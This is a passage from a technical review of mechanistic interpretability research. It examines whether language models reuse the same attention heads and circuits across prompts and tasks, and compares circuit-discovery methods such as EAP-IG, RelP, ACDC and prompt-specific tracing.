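If this account is correct, two prompts for the same task may differ mainly in how strongly they activate the same heads. Counting shared heads would not reveal this difference, because each active head counts once no matter how active it is.

### The same organisation with different heads

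A model can also process two prompts through the same sequence of steps without using the same heads. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a sequence for instruction following. The method compares a base model with a version trained to follow instructions, which has the same architecture but different weights.

They first computed an instruction direction v. This is the average difference in the trained model's residual stream, at a chosen layer, between prompts with an instruction and the same prompts without it. Let F be the similarity between v and a model's residual stream at that layer. The researchers copied the weights of one head from the trained model into the base model, ran both models on the same prompt, and calculated

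(F_patched − F_base) / (F_trained − F_base)

A score of 1 means that this head's weights alone recover the trained model's similarity to v. An activation version of the test leaves the base model's weights unchanged and inserts the head's output from the trained model.

The comparison separates heads that look important because of their own weights from heads that look important because they collect signals from many earlier components. Patching the output of a middle-layer head may restore the instruction direction for the second reason, even if the head's own weights contribute little. Based on this evidence, Sun, Zhang and colleagues distinguish three stages. Early-layer components supply information about the instruction, middle-layer heads collect and route it, and later, instruction-specific components turn it into a response.

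Suppose that an instruction to answer in French passes through heads 3.1, 14.6 and 25.2, while an instruction to answer in capital letters passes through heads 4.7, 15.0 and 26.9. Both follow the three stages, but they have no head in common. Removing or patching the heads used for French would therefore have no effect on a prompt that asks for capitals. If the two instructions used the same heads, either intervention would affect both. Finding the same organisation across instructions is therefore not evidence that they share a circuit in the sense of sharing heads, although it does make a model easier to understand.

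Shared heads seem most likely in the middle stage, since collecting signals is useful for any instruction. These heads would raise the same doubt as the common readout in the cue experiments.

Weight patching finds only what training added. If training left a head's weights unchanged, copying them into the base model does nothing, so the head scores zero however much it contributes. The method would therefore miss a default route that the base model already had.

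### How many heads a task needs

The studies so far start from short lists of heads, but a prompt may exert its influence through more heads than those lists include. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how three models with three to four billion parameters learn to label sentences from examples. The labels are mostly invented words. For instance, "The soup was cold and the waiter rude" might be labeled "bar", and "A gorgeous evening with old friends" might be labeled "foo". The model then has to label a new sentence.

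In their account, about twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence into the residual stream at the position of its label. When the model reaches the new sentence, about ninety heads in the upper layers find the labels that followed sentences of the same class and copy them. About two dozen others suppress whichever label came last. The copying heads alone are about 8% of the 1,152 heads in Qwen3-4B.

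The heads' direct contributions are also spread quite evenly. Gao and Gao measure a model's preference for the right label in nats, the unit of natural logarithms, so a preference of 1.3 nats means the right label is about 3.7 times as probable as the wrong one. No head directly adds more than 0.2 nats, so a preference of 1.3 nats requires at least seven heads. A change of 1.3 nats between two prompts requires at least four, because a head that goes from −0.2 to +0.2 contributes 0.4.

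The lower bound of seven heads assumes that heads supply the whole 1.3 nats. MLP blocks also write to the answer, so fewer heads could be enough on a given prompt. But the other experiments suggest that many heads are involved. No single head that writes the sentence classes accounts for more than 5% of that step's effect, and removing six of the most prominent had no more effect than removing six random heads from the same layers. Amplifying a few of the copying heads could not make up for the loss of the others.

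This is consistent with the finding that resetting eight heads reverses 92% of flips in Llama-3.1-8B, since eight heads may control an answer that many more contribute to. The figure of 0.2 nats includes only what a head adds to the answer directly, but patching a head also changes what later heads do. A moderate effect can also be enough to reverse a flip.

Gao and Gao don't study instructions, but one of their results suggests that information from examples and information from the meaning of words can take different routes through a model, even within one prompt. When the labels are meaningful words for the two classes, the model can learn from the examples or go by what the labels mean. The same types of heads carried the part of the answer that followed the examples, while the part that followed the labels' meaning lay outside the circuit.

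The circuit also has a default, which favours no answer. If no label repeats in the prompt, the copying heads attend mostly to the first token and copy nothing in particular. An early signal that a label has repeated shifts their attention away from the first token.

All three models carry out these steps, but the heads that perform each role vary, so the models again match in how the steps are organised.

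### From counted symbols to written reports

Examples and instructions for the same task at least mention the same things. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) compared inputs with less in common: strings of meaningless symbols and reports in English. They used Pythia-410M, a small model with 384 attention heads.

The symbolic prompts contain 200 letters, each B or C, followed by 50 As and a request to choose between two words such as "various" and "successful". Neither word is correct. The researchers compared prompts with 50 Bs and 150 Cs to prompts with the numbers reversed, and measured how far the logit difference between the two words changed. They call this change, Δ, the count effect. They then searched for small sets of heads that did well on two tests. Setting the heads' outputs to zero should remove the count effect, and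 replacing those outputs with averages from the opposite count should reproduce it. The score for removal is

1 − |Δ_after removal| / |Δ|

The best sets contained between one and twelve heads, depending on how the letters were arranged, and removed 65.5% to 91.6% of the effect. A single head removed 90.6% when all the Bs came first, but twelve heads removed only 65.5% when all the Cs came first. Random sets from the same layers removed 2% to 7%.

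For the English version, the model read sixteen reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and answered whether more of them supported one state than the other. Li and colleagues removed eight heads they had chosen using only symbolic prompts with "yes" and "no" as the possible answers. This lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, while removing random sets of heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8.

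The heads evidently matter in both settings, but Li and colleagues leave open whether the heads carry the same signal in each. When they patched heads in English prompts, they took the replacement outputs from other English prompts, not from the symbolic ones. They also state that success on their two tests doesn't make the heads an isolated circuit, because the rest of the model keeps running during each intervention. Since both tasks end in "yes" or "no", some of the eight heads may just help to choose between those two words.

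The transfer was less reliable between different arrangements of the same symbols. Li and colleagues selected sets of eight heads under one arrangement and tested them under another. Their recovery score is 1 for a perfect reproduction of the count effect and 0 for a result no better than leaving the model alone. Scores ranged from −0.84 to 0.89 across arrangements, but stayed between 0.70 and 0.96 when they kept the arrangement and reworded the request for an answer. In this small model, which heads carry the evidence depends more on the order in which it appears than on how the question is phrased.

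## Automatic circuit extraction across unrelated tasks

The studies so far mostly compared prompts that had something in common, such as a lettered answer or a word to copy. If a model has one default circuit, the same components should also matter for tasks as different as adding numbers and answering science questions. Li and Subramani, in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this with 1,000 examples of each of six tasks:

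- Addition asks for the sum of two two-digit numbers.
- Boolean Logic asks for the value of an expression such as "true and (false or true)".
- IOI asks for the name that a sentence does not repeat.
- CopyColors describes the colours of several objects and asks for the colour of one, with four lettered options.
- ARC Easy and ARC Challenge are two sets of multiple-choice science questions from one benchmark.

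Li and Subramani used Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, the instruction-tuned version of each, and Qwen3-4B. Tracing thirty circuits by hand would take far too long, and so would patching every component. Qwen3-4B has 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, so patching them one at a time on 1,000 examples would require over a million runs per task. They instead used two automatic methods that estimate the effect of a patch without performing it.

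### Estimating the effect of a patch

Both methods build on attribution patching, which has three steps:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt x and on a corrupted prompt x′ with a different correct answer, and save the output a_c of every component c.
2. Calculate the gradient of a metric L with respect to each component's output in the clean run. The gradient is the rate at which L would change if that output changed slightly. Li and Subramani used the log-probability of the correct answer as L.
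3. Multiply the difference between the component's two outputs by its gradient:

score_c = (a_c(x′) − a_c(x)) · ∂L/∂a_c

One backward pass yields the gradients for all components. The procedure therefore takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components the model has.

The score assumes that L changes at a constant rate between the clean output and the corrupted one. This assumption fails in an invented example where a head's output is a single number z and L is 1/(1 + e^−z), a curve that levels off at 1. If z is 6 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run, a real patch lowers L from 0.998 to 0.119, a fall of 0.88. But the curve is almost flat at z = 6, so attribution patching predicts a fall of only 0.02, and the head looks irrelevant.

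Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, reduced this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts. They call the method edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). Li and Subramani used it in this form:

score_c = (a_c(x′) − a_c(x)) · (1/m) Σ_k ∂L(e′ + (k/m)(e − e′))/∂a_c

Here e and e′ are the token vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts, and k runs from 0 to m − 1. Li and Subramani used m = 5. With that value and z moving in equal steps, the predicted fall in the example is 0.94, close to the true 0.88.

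In *RelP*, Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) modified the gradient by treating some quantities, including the attention weights, as constants during the backward pass. This method, relevance patching, makes the scores less noisy. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large on IOI, scores from ordinary attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with the effects of real patches, while RelP scores had a correlation of 0.956. But with constant attention weights, a head's score leaves out any effect the head has by changing what a later head attends to, which is how the S-Inhibition Heads in the IOI circuit work.

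The scores are estimates, and their accuracy varies by task. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared attribution scores with the effects of real patches. For the five components with the largest true effects in Gemma-2-2B, the average error was 17% of the range of true effects on IOI and 52% on a factual recall task. Integrating the gradients for each head separately reduced these errors to 7% and 41%. In GPT-2 small, real patching ranked head 4.11 seventh on IOI, but attribution patching ranked it 27th, so a circuit limited to the top 20 heads by attribution score would have left it out.

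### Measuring reuse, overlap and specificity

For each example, Li and Subramani kept the 10% of components with the highest scores. A task's circuit consists of the components that appear in at least half of its 1,000 example circuits. They also tried other cut-offs. *Reuse* is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. If S is the task's circuit and C_i is the circuit for example i,

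reuse = (1/n) Σ_i |S ∩ C_i| / |C_i|

For two different tasks, they used the Jaccard overlap:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

As an invented example, a model has 500 heads, and the circuits for two tasks have 50 heads each, with ten in common. Together the circuits contain 90 different heads, so the overlap is 10/90, or 0.11. Two random sets of 50 would share 50 × 50/500 = 5 heads on average, an overlap of about 0.05. Hanna and colleagues use the hypergeometric distribution to calculate how often chance alone would produce a given overlap. Here, random sets would share ten or more heads about 2% of the time.

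If we add 25 MLP blocks to the model and 20 of them to each circuit, with 16 in common, each circuit has 70 components and the two share 26. The overlap doubles to 26/114, or 0.23. Treating all 525 components as equally likely to be in a circuit gives a chance level of 0.07, which is too low because two random sets of 20 blocks out of 25 share 16 on average. A fairer chance level is 21 shared components (16 blocks and 5 heads), or an overlap of 0.18. The MLP blocks therefore double the overlap without adding any evidence that the tasks share more components than expected by chance.

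A similar problem can arise among heads if the important ones cluster in a few layers. Pandey therefore also used a chance level that accounts for the layers.

Overlap compares lists of components, whereas *specificity* compares the effects of removing them. Li and Subramani set a circuit's outputs to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. Let Δ(A, B) be the number of percentage points that task A loses when they remove task B's circuit. The specificity gap for task A is

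gap_A = Δ(A, A) − the average of Δ(A, B) over the other five tasks

If removing Addition's own circuit lowered its score by 60 points, and removing another task's circuit lowered it by 20 points on average, the gap would be 40 points. A gap near zero means that removing another task's circuit lowers the score about as much as removing the task's own circuit.

### Circuits that serve every task

| Unit | Method | Median reuse within a task | Mean overlap between tasks | Mean specificity gap |
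|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | about 0.38 | 5.4 points |
| Single MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.12 or less | 29.4 points |
| Single MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.12 or less | 26.8 points |

Largely the same whole components recur across examples, and many also recur across tasks. Removing a task's own circuit hurts performance on that task only slightly more than removing another task's circuit. The 5.4-point gap for RelP comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it is about 13 points. In the other three models, it is between −1.0 and 1.1 points. Replacing the outputs with averages instead of zeros gave similar results.

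In the Gemma models, the type of component explains much of the overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks, so the overlap is weaker evidence for a default circuit than it first appears. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, and EAP-IG scores the blocks so highly that a typical task circuit contains about 22 of them and one or two heads. Two random sets of 22 blocks would share between 18 and 19 on average, and the circuits for two tasks share only slightly more, about 20 components.

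The small specificity gap is also less surprising because removing 22 of 26 MLP blocks would probably disable almost any task. If removing either of two circuits reduces a task's accuracy to the level of guessing, the gap will be zero even if the circuits do different jobs.

It also affects the test of whether the circuits matter. Removing an EAP-IG circuit reduced accuracy more than removing a random control set did, by an average of 56% of the model's original accuracy. The control was meant to have as many MLP blocks as the circuit, all from outside it. In Gemma-2-2B, only about four MLP blocks are outside the circuit, so the control can't have had as many, and the comparison probably overstates the circuit's importance.

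Li and Subramani also separated the components that two circuits share from those exclusive to one, counting only components that appear in every example's circuit. Removing the shared components did the most damage on every task except Addition. The components exclusive to Addition's circuit accounted for 95% of its accuracy, but removing them eliminated only 25% of the other tasks' accuracy. For the remaining tasks, the exclusive components either mattered little or mattered just as much to other tasks.

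Overlap also depends on the form of the answer. Under RelP, the CopyColors circuit has an overlap of 0.46 to 0.86 with the ARC circuits, compared with about 0.38 for the average pair of tasks. CopyColors is about coloured objects and the two ARC tasks are about science, but all three require the letter of an option as the answer. A shared readout, like the one suspected in the cue experiments, would produce this pattern.

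### Fourteen MLP blocks and three heads

Li and Subramani used EAP-IG on Llama-3.2-3B and found 17 components that belong to all six task circuits. Fourteen are MLP blocks and three are attention heads, the type of component that the default circuit claim concerns.

The six circuits have only three heads in common, even though heads make up between 51% and 74% of each circuit, or about 29 to 46 of the model's 672. That overlap is far more than chance would produce, but it is only about a tenth of the heads even in the circuit with the fewest heads. By contrast, all six circuits share 14 MLP blocks, which is close to the maximum possible because the circuits with the fewest MLP blocks have about 16.

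The Addition circuit includes all 28 MLP blocks, so its overlap with the other circuits in heads alone can be roughly estimated. On average, it shares about 26 components with each other task's circuit. About 18 of these are MLP blocks, since each of the other circuits contains about that many. That leaves about eight shared heads, out of 29 in the Addition circuit and about 40 in each of the others. This is more than expected by chance, since random sets of heads of these sizes would share fewer than two. But the overlap falls from 0.29 for all components to about 0.13 for heads.

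One of the three heads common to all tasks, 4.10, is an attention sink. The term usually refers to a token, most often the first, that gets much of the heads' attention regardless of its meaning, but Li and Subramani use it for a head that attends this way. Since attention weights add up to one, a head with nothing useful to copy still has to attend to something. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that sinks keep information from different tokens from mixing too much. The first token is often a special marker for the beginning of the text, but it can become a sink without being this marker. When *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) moved the marker to the 16th position, heads still attended to it, but a sink also formed at the first position.

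At the last token of the prompt, head 4.10 puts 76% of its attention on the marker and 10% on the body of the prompt. A head like this can appear in every circuit without carrying task-specific information. But it may do more at other positions, because the attribution scores sum its effects over all positions, while the researchers recorded its attention only from the last one.

The other two heads look more like parts of a general route. Head 15.18 gives 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt, and it favours the digits in Addition, the words "true" and "false" in Boolean Logic, and the names in IOI. Head 9.21 attends to both the marker and the prompt, and in the multiple-choice tasks it attends to the option letters more than about 90% of heads do. Both heads seem to collect whatever information the task requires. However, the evidence is limited to attention patterns on 16 prompts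 per task, and these patterns can't establish how much either head contributes to the answers.

### Smaller units share less

The table shows a very different result for single neurons, the smallest units inside an MLP block. The neurons that matter change from one example to the next, and the few that recur within a task are mostly specific to that task.

Part of this contrast follows from the size of the units. Suppose an MLP block has 1,000 neurons, and one task uses the first hundred while another uses the second hundred. The two tasks overlap completely if we count blocks, but not at all if we count neurons. Both counts are correct, but only the neuron count gives researchers reason to expect that they can disable one task without harming the other.

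The neuron experiments also remove much less of the model. In Gemma-2-2B, the average EAP-IG neuron circuit contains 2,242 of 239,616 neurons, or less than 1%, while the component circuits include most of the MLP blocks. Removing less leaves more room for the damage to differ between tasks, so the larger specificity gap for neurons isn't due only to neurons being more specialised than components.

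The neuron circuits also leave out attention heads, so they can't show whether heads are specific to a task. Li and Subramani's test on Gemma-2-2B comes closer because it covers the residual stream, which includes the heads' outputs. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that split the stream into thousands of features, few of which are active at once. On average, removing a task's own feature circuit reduced accuracy more than removing another task's did, and the difference was 28% of the original accuracy, close to the 30% for neurons. Within a task, 17% of an example's features belonged to the task's circuit, compared with 9% for neurons and over 90% for whole components.

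In the feature circuit for IOI, a feature can recur across examples without being important. Removing the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing the top features for each example separately made the correct name far less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between examples.

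Connections between components are another small unit for comparing circuits. Hanna and colleagues compared tasks in GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 possible connections. Every pair of circuits had a component overlap of at least about 0.25, but the overlap in connections was often between 0.05 and 0.15. Two tasks can therefore share heads and MLP blocks but pass information between them along different paths.

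They also found that overlap is a poor guide to whether circuits do the same job. One task was to name a country given its capital, and another was to name the category of a thing, such as "gems" for diamonds. The two circuits had a component overlap of 0.58. The category circuit recovered about 61% as much performance on the capitals task as that task's own circuit did, but the capitals circuit recovered only 20% on the category task. A single overlap figure can't describe this asymmetry, which is probably due in part to the category circuit's larger size.

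The rule for selecting heads matters as much as the unit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* ranks components by their total effect on a task, which favours components that every task needs. *CASS* (2026), a method for merging models, instead ranks heads by how much more they contribute to one task than to the average task. Its top heads for different tasks overlap little, except for a moderate overlap between coding and mathematics. But this rule removes general-purpose heads by design, so neither its low overlap nor a high overlap under the first rule is good evidence about whether a default circuit exists.

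### Two methods, two circuits

Li and Subramani ran both EAP-IG and RelP on the same tasks and models. For the same task in the same model, the two methods' circuits overlap by 0.23 on average. Circuits for different tasks overlap more when the method stays the same, by an average of 0.56 for EAP-IG and about 0.38 for RelP. Changing the method therefore alters the circuit more than changing the task does, which should worry anyone who counts shared heads.

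One reason is that EAP-IG and RelP favour different types of component. In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, 98.5% of the components in EAP-IG circuits are MLP blocks, while attention heads make up between 38% and 73% of the components in RelP circuits. RelP also selects more components from the later layers. The two methods' scores for the same example are only weakly related, with a mean rank correlation of 0.36.

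The disagreement doesn't show which method is wrong, and both could be partly right, since a model may contain several circuits that account for the same behaviour. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that even one method, EAP-IG, can find a different circuit when given a new batch of examples from the same task.

A count such as "three heads are common to all six tasks" describes Llama-3.2-3B as scored by EAP-IG with a particular cut-off. Another method might find ten shared heads, or none. If one task's circuit is found with EAP-IG and another's with RelP, low overlap can't be attributed to the tasks, because the methods also differ. Even when the method is the same, some of the overlap may come from its bias toward certain components. A count is more convincing if two methods identify the same heads and actual patching confirms their effects.

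The four-cue experiments are less vulnerable to this problem because Gupta and colleagues ranked heads using real patches, and their main result is a recovery rate rather than a count of heads that appear on several lists.

### Reuse as a feature of models

Li and Subramani mostly treat low specificity as a limitation of circuit discovery, but they also offer a more favourable interpretation. Circuits for different tasks need not be distinct. Training may lead models to develop general-purpose operations, such as retrieving an item from the prompt, which may help them handle new tasks. The shared components would then be a real feature of the model and worth studying in their own right.

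This is plausible, and the behaviour of head 15.18 fits it well. But their experiments can't distinguish a reusable operation from basic processing that every computation needs. An MLP block that turns tokens into a usable form would appear in all six circuits, and removing it would harm all six tasks. The same would be true of a head that retrieves the relevant item, but only the head comes close to the proposed default circuit of attention heads.

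Li and Subramani raise the same objection to earlier work, including the 78% overlap between the IOI and Colored Objects circuits. The objection is weaker for that overlap, because the figure counts only heads and Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick also tested what the shared heads do.

The objection is harder to answer for the four-cue circuit, because the comparison with random heads doesn't show that the chosen heads have anything to do with cues. A stricter control would be to patch the eight heads that rank highest on an unrelated task, such as Addition, on the same flips. If those heads reversed nearly as many flips, the cue heads would be general-purpose. If they reversed few, the four cues would share something that other tasks do not, although that shared part could still be the readout for lettered answers.

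## Prompt-specific circuits and tests of whether they are interchangeable

Most of the circuits described so far come from averaging over many prompts. If a model used one set of heads for half of a task's prompts and another set for the other half, the average would look like a single circuit for the whole task.

In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt in the IOI task and concluded that none of their three models has a single circuit for it. This seriously challenges the idea of one stable circuit, because their prompts differ from one another much less than the four cues or the six unrelated tasks do. Makou and colleagues argue in reply that two circuits can look different and still perform the same computation, so researchers have to run each circuit on the other's inputs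 before calling them separate mechanisms.

### Tracing one prompt at a time

Franco and colleagues use their method, ACC++ (for "attention-causal communication"), to look for the reasons a head attends where it does. It needs only one ordinary run of the model, with no second prompt and no patching.

Apart from a scaling factor and the encoding of positions, a head at position i gives an earlier position j the attention score x_iᵀ Ω x_j, where Ω is a matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. Singular value decomposition splits Ω into parts. Part k reads a direction u_k at position i and a direction v_k at position j, and has a strength σ_k. Since x_i is the sum of the outputs o_c of earlier components, the score is

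score(i, j) = Σ_c Σ_k (o_c · u_k) σ_k (v_k · x_j)

Each term is what one component contributes through one direction, and it counts as a candidate signal. A similar sum covers what earlier components wrote at position j. The method then takes three steps:

1. Estimate how much each candidate contributes to the head's attention weight on the chosen token, using integrated gradients as in EAP-IG.
2. Remove candidates, starting with the largest, until the weight falls below a threshold.
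3. Record the removed candidates as the connections that made the head attend to that token.

In an invented example, a head puts a weight of 0.8 on "Mary" and the threshold is 0.3. Removing the strongest signal lowers the weight to 0.5, and removing the next lowers it to 0.2. The circuit then gets these two connections into the head. The tracing starts from the components that directly raise the logit of the correct name and works backwards, repeating these steps for every head it reaches.

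The resulting circuit is more detailed than a list of heads, because each connection specifies a direction as well as a sender and a receiver. But the trace stops at MLP blocks, so it doesn't show what caused a block to write a signal. The threshold comes from a rule of thumb. The method also measures each signal's effect on attention, which may differ from its effect on the answer.

### Families of prompts

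Franco and colleagues generated 3,000 prompts from 15 sentence templates and two orders of the names. In the ABBA order, the correct name comes first, as in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to". In the BABA order, it comes second, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". The team traced the circuit for each prompt the model answered correctly and grouped the circuits by Jaccard overlap.

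In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clearly separate families, one for each name order. Pythia-160M has a similar size and design, but its circuits grouped mainly by sentence template, with little sign of a split by name order. Gemma-2-2B showed only weak groups, and circuits for the same template overlapped hardly more than circuits for any two prompts in the dataset. Franco and colleagues take this as a sign that Gemma responds to finer details of the prompt. The weak grouping could also come from noise, since small changes in attention can move a signal above or below the threshold.

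The comparison between families uses a representative circuit from each, the one with the highest average overlap with the rest of its family. For the two GPT-2 families, it lists 18 heads for the ABBA representative and 21 for the BABA one. Eleven heads are on both lists, an overlap of 0.39, while random sets of these sizes would share two or three. The shared heads include many already known from the IOI circuit: Duplicate Token Head 3.0, Induction Heads 5.5 and 5.9, S-Inhibition Heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, and Name Mover Head 9.9. Each list describes a single prompt, so some of their differences may be unrelated to name order.

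The families differ more in the signals that the shared heads receive. Many of these signals are alike, but those that steer head 9.9 have a negative cosine similarity between the two families. In the BABA prompt, four heads mark "Kelly" with a feature described as "second item in a parallel pair", which leads head 9.9 to attend to "Kelly". In the ABBA prompt the answer is the first item, so this feature can't identify it, and head 9.9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model generated these descriptions automatically, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive.

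A single mechanism could also produce a negative cosine. In *Talking Heads*, changing the scale of one direction determined which of the two names a Name Mover Head avoided. One mechanism with a setting for each position would therefore send opposite signals for the two orders. That would explain the reversal at head 9.9, but not why the lists of heads differ.

The choice of unit matters here as well. The families were most distinct when the researchers counted directions as part of a connection, and less distinct when they compared only components or only connections. Much of the evidence for prompt-specific circuits is therefore about what heads communicate, while the default circuit claim is about which heads make up the circuit. The revised version of *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* is also more cautious. Its abstract describes well-defined clusters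 of circuits and omits the earlier claim that IOI has no single circuit.

The revised version adds a test with prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. In the multilingual model mGPT, circuits grouped first by name order and then by language within each order. The more two languages differed in syntax or ancestry, the less their circuits overlapped, with correlations of 0.83 for syntax and 0.88 for ancestry. These correlations are based on only six language pairs.

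### Repetition with two causes

*Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) compares two kinds of prompts that lead to exactly the same output. Language models sometimes get stuck repeating the same words. Mahaut and Franzon gave Pythia-1.4B the first 50 characters of 16,000 ordinary texts and let it continue each one, choosing the most probable token at every step. It fell into a loop in 82% of cases. For each loop, they built a second prompt that simply contains the looping words twice, which also made the model repeat them. The first kind of prompt is "natural", and the second is an example of in-context learning, because the prompt demonstrates the pattern.

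To see what each head contributes, they trained a linear map from the head's output to the vocabulary. They then checked whether the head favoured the token that continues the loop over the most likely token that would break it. They found one group of heads that was active in both conditions and others that were active in only one:

| Head in Pythia-1.4B | After natural text | After a demonstrated pattern |
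|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | Peaks at the second repetition, then fades | Favours the loop throughout |
| 9.9 | Peaks at the second repetition, then fades slowly | Fades quickly after the second repetition |
| 8.12 | Favours the loop | Works against the loop |
| 10.2 | Almost inactive | Favours the loop |

(Head 9.9 here is unrelated to head 9.9 in GPT-2 small.) After natural text, most other heads also slightly promoted the loop. After a demonstrated pattern, most had no effect, and a few increasingly counteracted it.

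The timing could explain the shared heads. Once the model has repeated itself twice after natural text, its context contains the same kind of pattern as the second prompt, and the heads that copy demonstrated patterns become active. Different causes would therefore start the loop, and a shared mechanism would then help sustain it. Similarly, in the cue experiments, different influences may reach the same late heads by different routes.

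The evidence for separate mechanisms is weaker than it may appear, because Mahaut and Franzon did not patch or remove any heads. A head whose output favours a token may have little effect on the model's choice, and heads that act through other heads can go unnoticed. When the model sampled from several likely tokens, demonstrated loops kept nearly the same words as the prompt included more repetitions, while natural loops changed more. But the prompts in the two conditions contain different text, which could produce this difference even if the same heads were active. In Pythia-70M, the smallest model they tested, the same two heads dominated in both conditions.

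### Circuits for rare and common words

Makou and colleagues kept the task and the form of the prompt fixed, changed only how common the words were, and checked whether the circuits still differed.

Each prompt is a string of unrelated words: five words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again. The model has to repeat the target next. The task does not depend on how often a word occurs in ordinary text, and all but the smallest model got at least 92.9% of prompts right whether the words were rare or common.

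The researchers divided words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, and added a control condition with words from all four. To find the circuits, they used ACDC, which tests a model's connections one by one. It replaces each connection's signal with the one from a corrupted prompt, in which the first five words do not repeat, and removes the connection from the circuit if the model's output hardly changes. Five conditions, five Pythia models and three repetitions with new words gave 75 circuits.

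| Model | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 88% | 86% |

In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rare and common words overlap by 0.37, but two circuits for the same condition overlap by only 0.39. The low overlap between conditions is therefore weak evidence that the model handles rare and common words differently, since almost all of the variation comes from running the search again with new words. Word frequency does affect which connections the search selects, because the gap between the two overlaps is statistically reliable in every model, but the gap is never larger than 0.032.

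### Running each circuit on the other inputs

The last two columns of the table come from a transfer test. The researchers ran each circuit on prompts from every condition while replacing the signals on all other connections with those from corrupted prompts. If a circuit contained a mechanism for rare words, it should do much worse on common words. Average accuracy fell by only one to three percentage points.

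Makou and colleagues express this as transfer efficiency. They start from the universal core, which consists of the connections that appear in all five conditions, and add connections that belong to the circuit for one condition. Transfer efficiency is

average gain in accuracy on the other conditions / gain on the circuit's own condition

A transfer efficiency of 100% means the added connections help every condition equally, and a value near 0% means they help only their own condition. In Pythia-1.4B, the gains were 73.3 and 75.6 points, so transfer efficiency was 97%. It was 81% in Pythia-70M and 93% to 96% in the other three models.

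The researchers describe the added connections as those found in only one condition. But in every model the gain equals the whole difference in accuracy between the universal core and the full circuit, so the added set seems to include everything outside the universal core, even connections that several conditions share. If so, the test still shows the main point, that whole circuits are largely interchangeable, but it doesn't isolate the connections that only one condition has.

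In every model above 70M, connections that appear in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the universal core and the full circuit. Connections found in a single condition added almost no further accuracy. They are also unstable, since only about 1% of them appeared in all three repetitions of the search, compared with 57% to 82% of the universal connections.

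The qualification "common to most conditions" matters. The strict universal core, which is the intersection of all five lists, kept 71% of the circuits' accuracy in Pythia-70M but only 14% in Pythia-1.4B, the largest model. This is probably because a larger model has more alternative connections for the same step, so the search picks different ones each time.

The universal core contains a disproportionate number of previous token heads and induction heads, which together copy repeated sequences. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads with the typical attention pattern of an induction head belong to the core. The connections found in only one condition more often involve attention sinks or heads that spread their attention widely. So the heads with a recognisable role in copying are largely the same whatever the words, and the circuit varies mostly in its less important parts.

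Makou and colleagues also took the residual stream at the last token of one prompt and inserted it into a prompt from another frequency band. In the four larger models, the answer followed the inserted state at least 94% of the time, as it did within a band. This is limited evidence that the bands share a circuit, because they report the result for the layer where the exchange worked best, such as layer 21 of 24 in Pythia-1.4B. A state that close to the output may already contain the chosen word, in which case the exchange would succeed even if the model had found the word in two different ways.

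Circuits kept a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points on their own condition in all five models. The researchers attribute this to their use of signals from corrupted prompts, since the advantage disappeared when they set the signals to zero instead. But in the three largest models, zeroing left the circuits almost unable to do the task, with gains below half a point, so an advantage could hardly have appeared. With average signals, transfer efficiency in Pythia-1.4B was 66%, though the difference from full transfer was not statistically significant. We can rule out large differences between the circuits for rare and common words, but not small ones.

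The result also holds for a second task, in which the model chooses "is" or "are" to match a subject despite a nearer noun of the opposite number. In another 75 circuits, transfer efficiency was between 94% and 99% across the three bands with words of matching length. Pythia-410M was the only model with a reliable advantage for a circuit's own band (1.9 points).

### Scoring components or connections

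Many earlier studies would have missed this variation because they scored circuits by component, which keeps all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit. If a head has 50 outgoing connections and the search selected one, a test by component keeps all 50, while a test by connection keeps only the selected one and replaces the signals on the other 49.

In Pythia-1.4B, the universal core reached about 12% accuracy when the researchers kept only its own connections, and about 97% when they kept every connection from its components, a gain of 85 points. In Pythia-70M, the gain was 22 points. An incomplete circuit can therefore score almost perfectly in the second kind of test, because much of its accuracy comes from connections that the search rejected.

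The higher score greatly overstates how well the selected connections explain the behaviour, but leaving heads' connections intact is a reasonable way to test whether those heads are sufficient. The cue experiments test a claim of that kind by patching the whole output of each head. Their results can show that several cues depend on the same heads, but not that the cues act through the same connections.

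The 97% figure is limited evidence even about components. The universal core includes between 48% and 91% of the circuits' components, depending on the model. If the core is a large part of the model, it isn't surprising that leaving all of the core's connections intact preserves the behaviour.

### A model with two known routes

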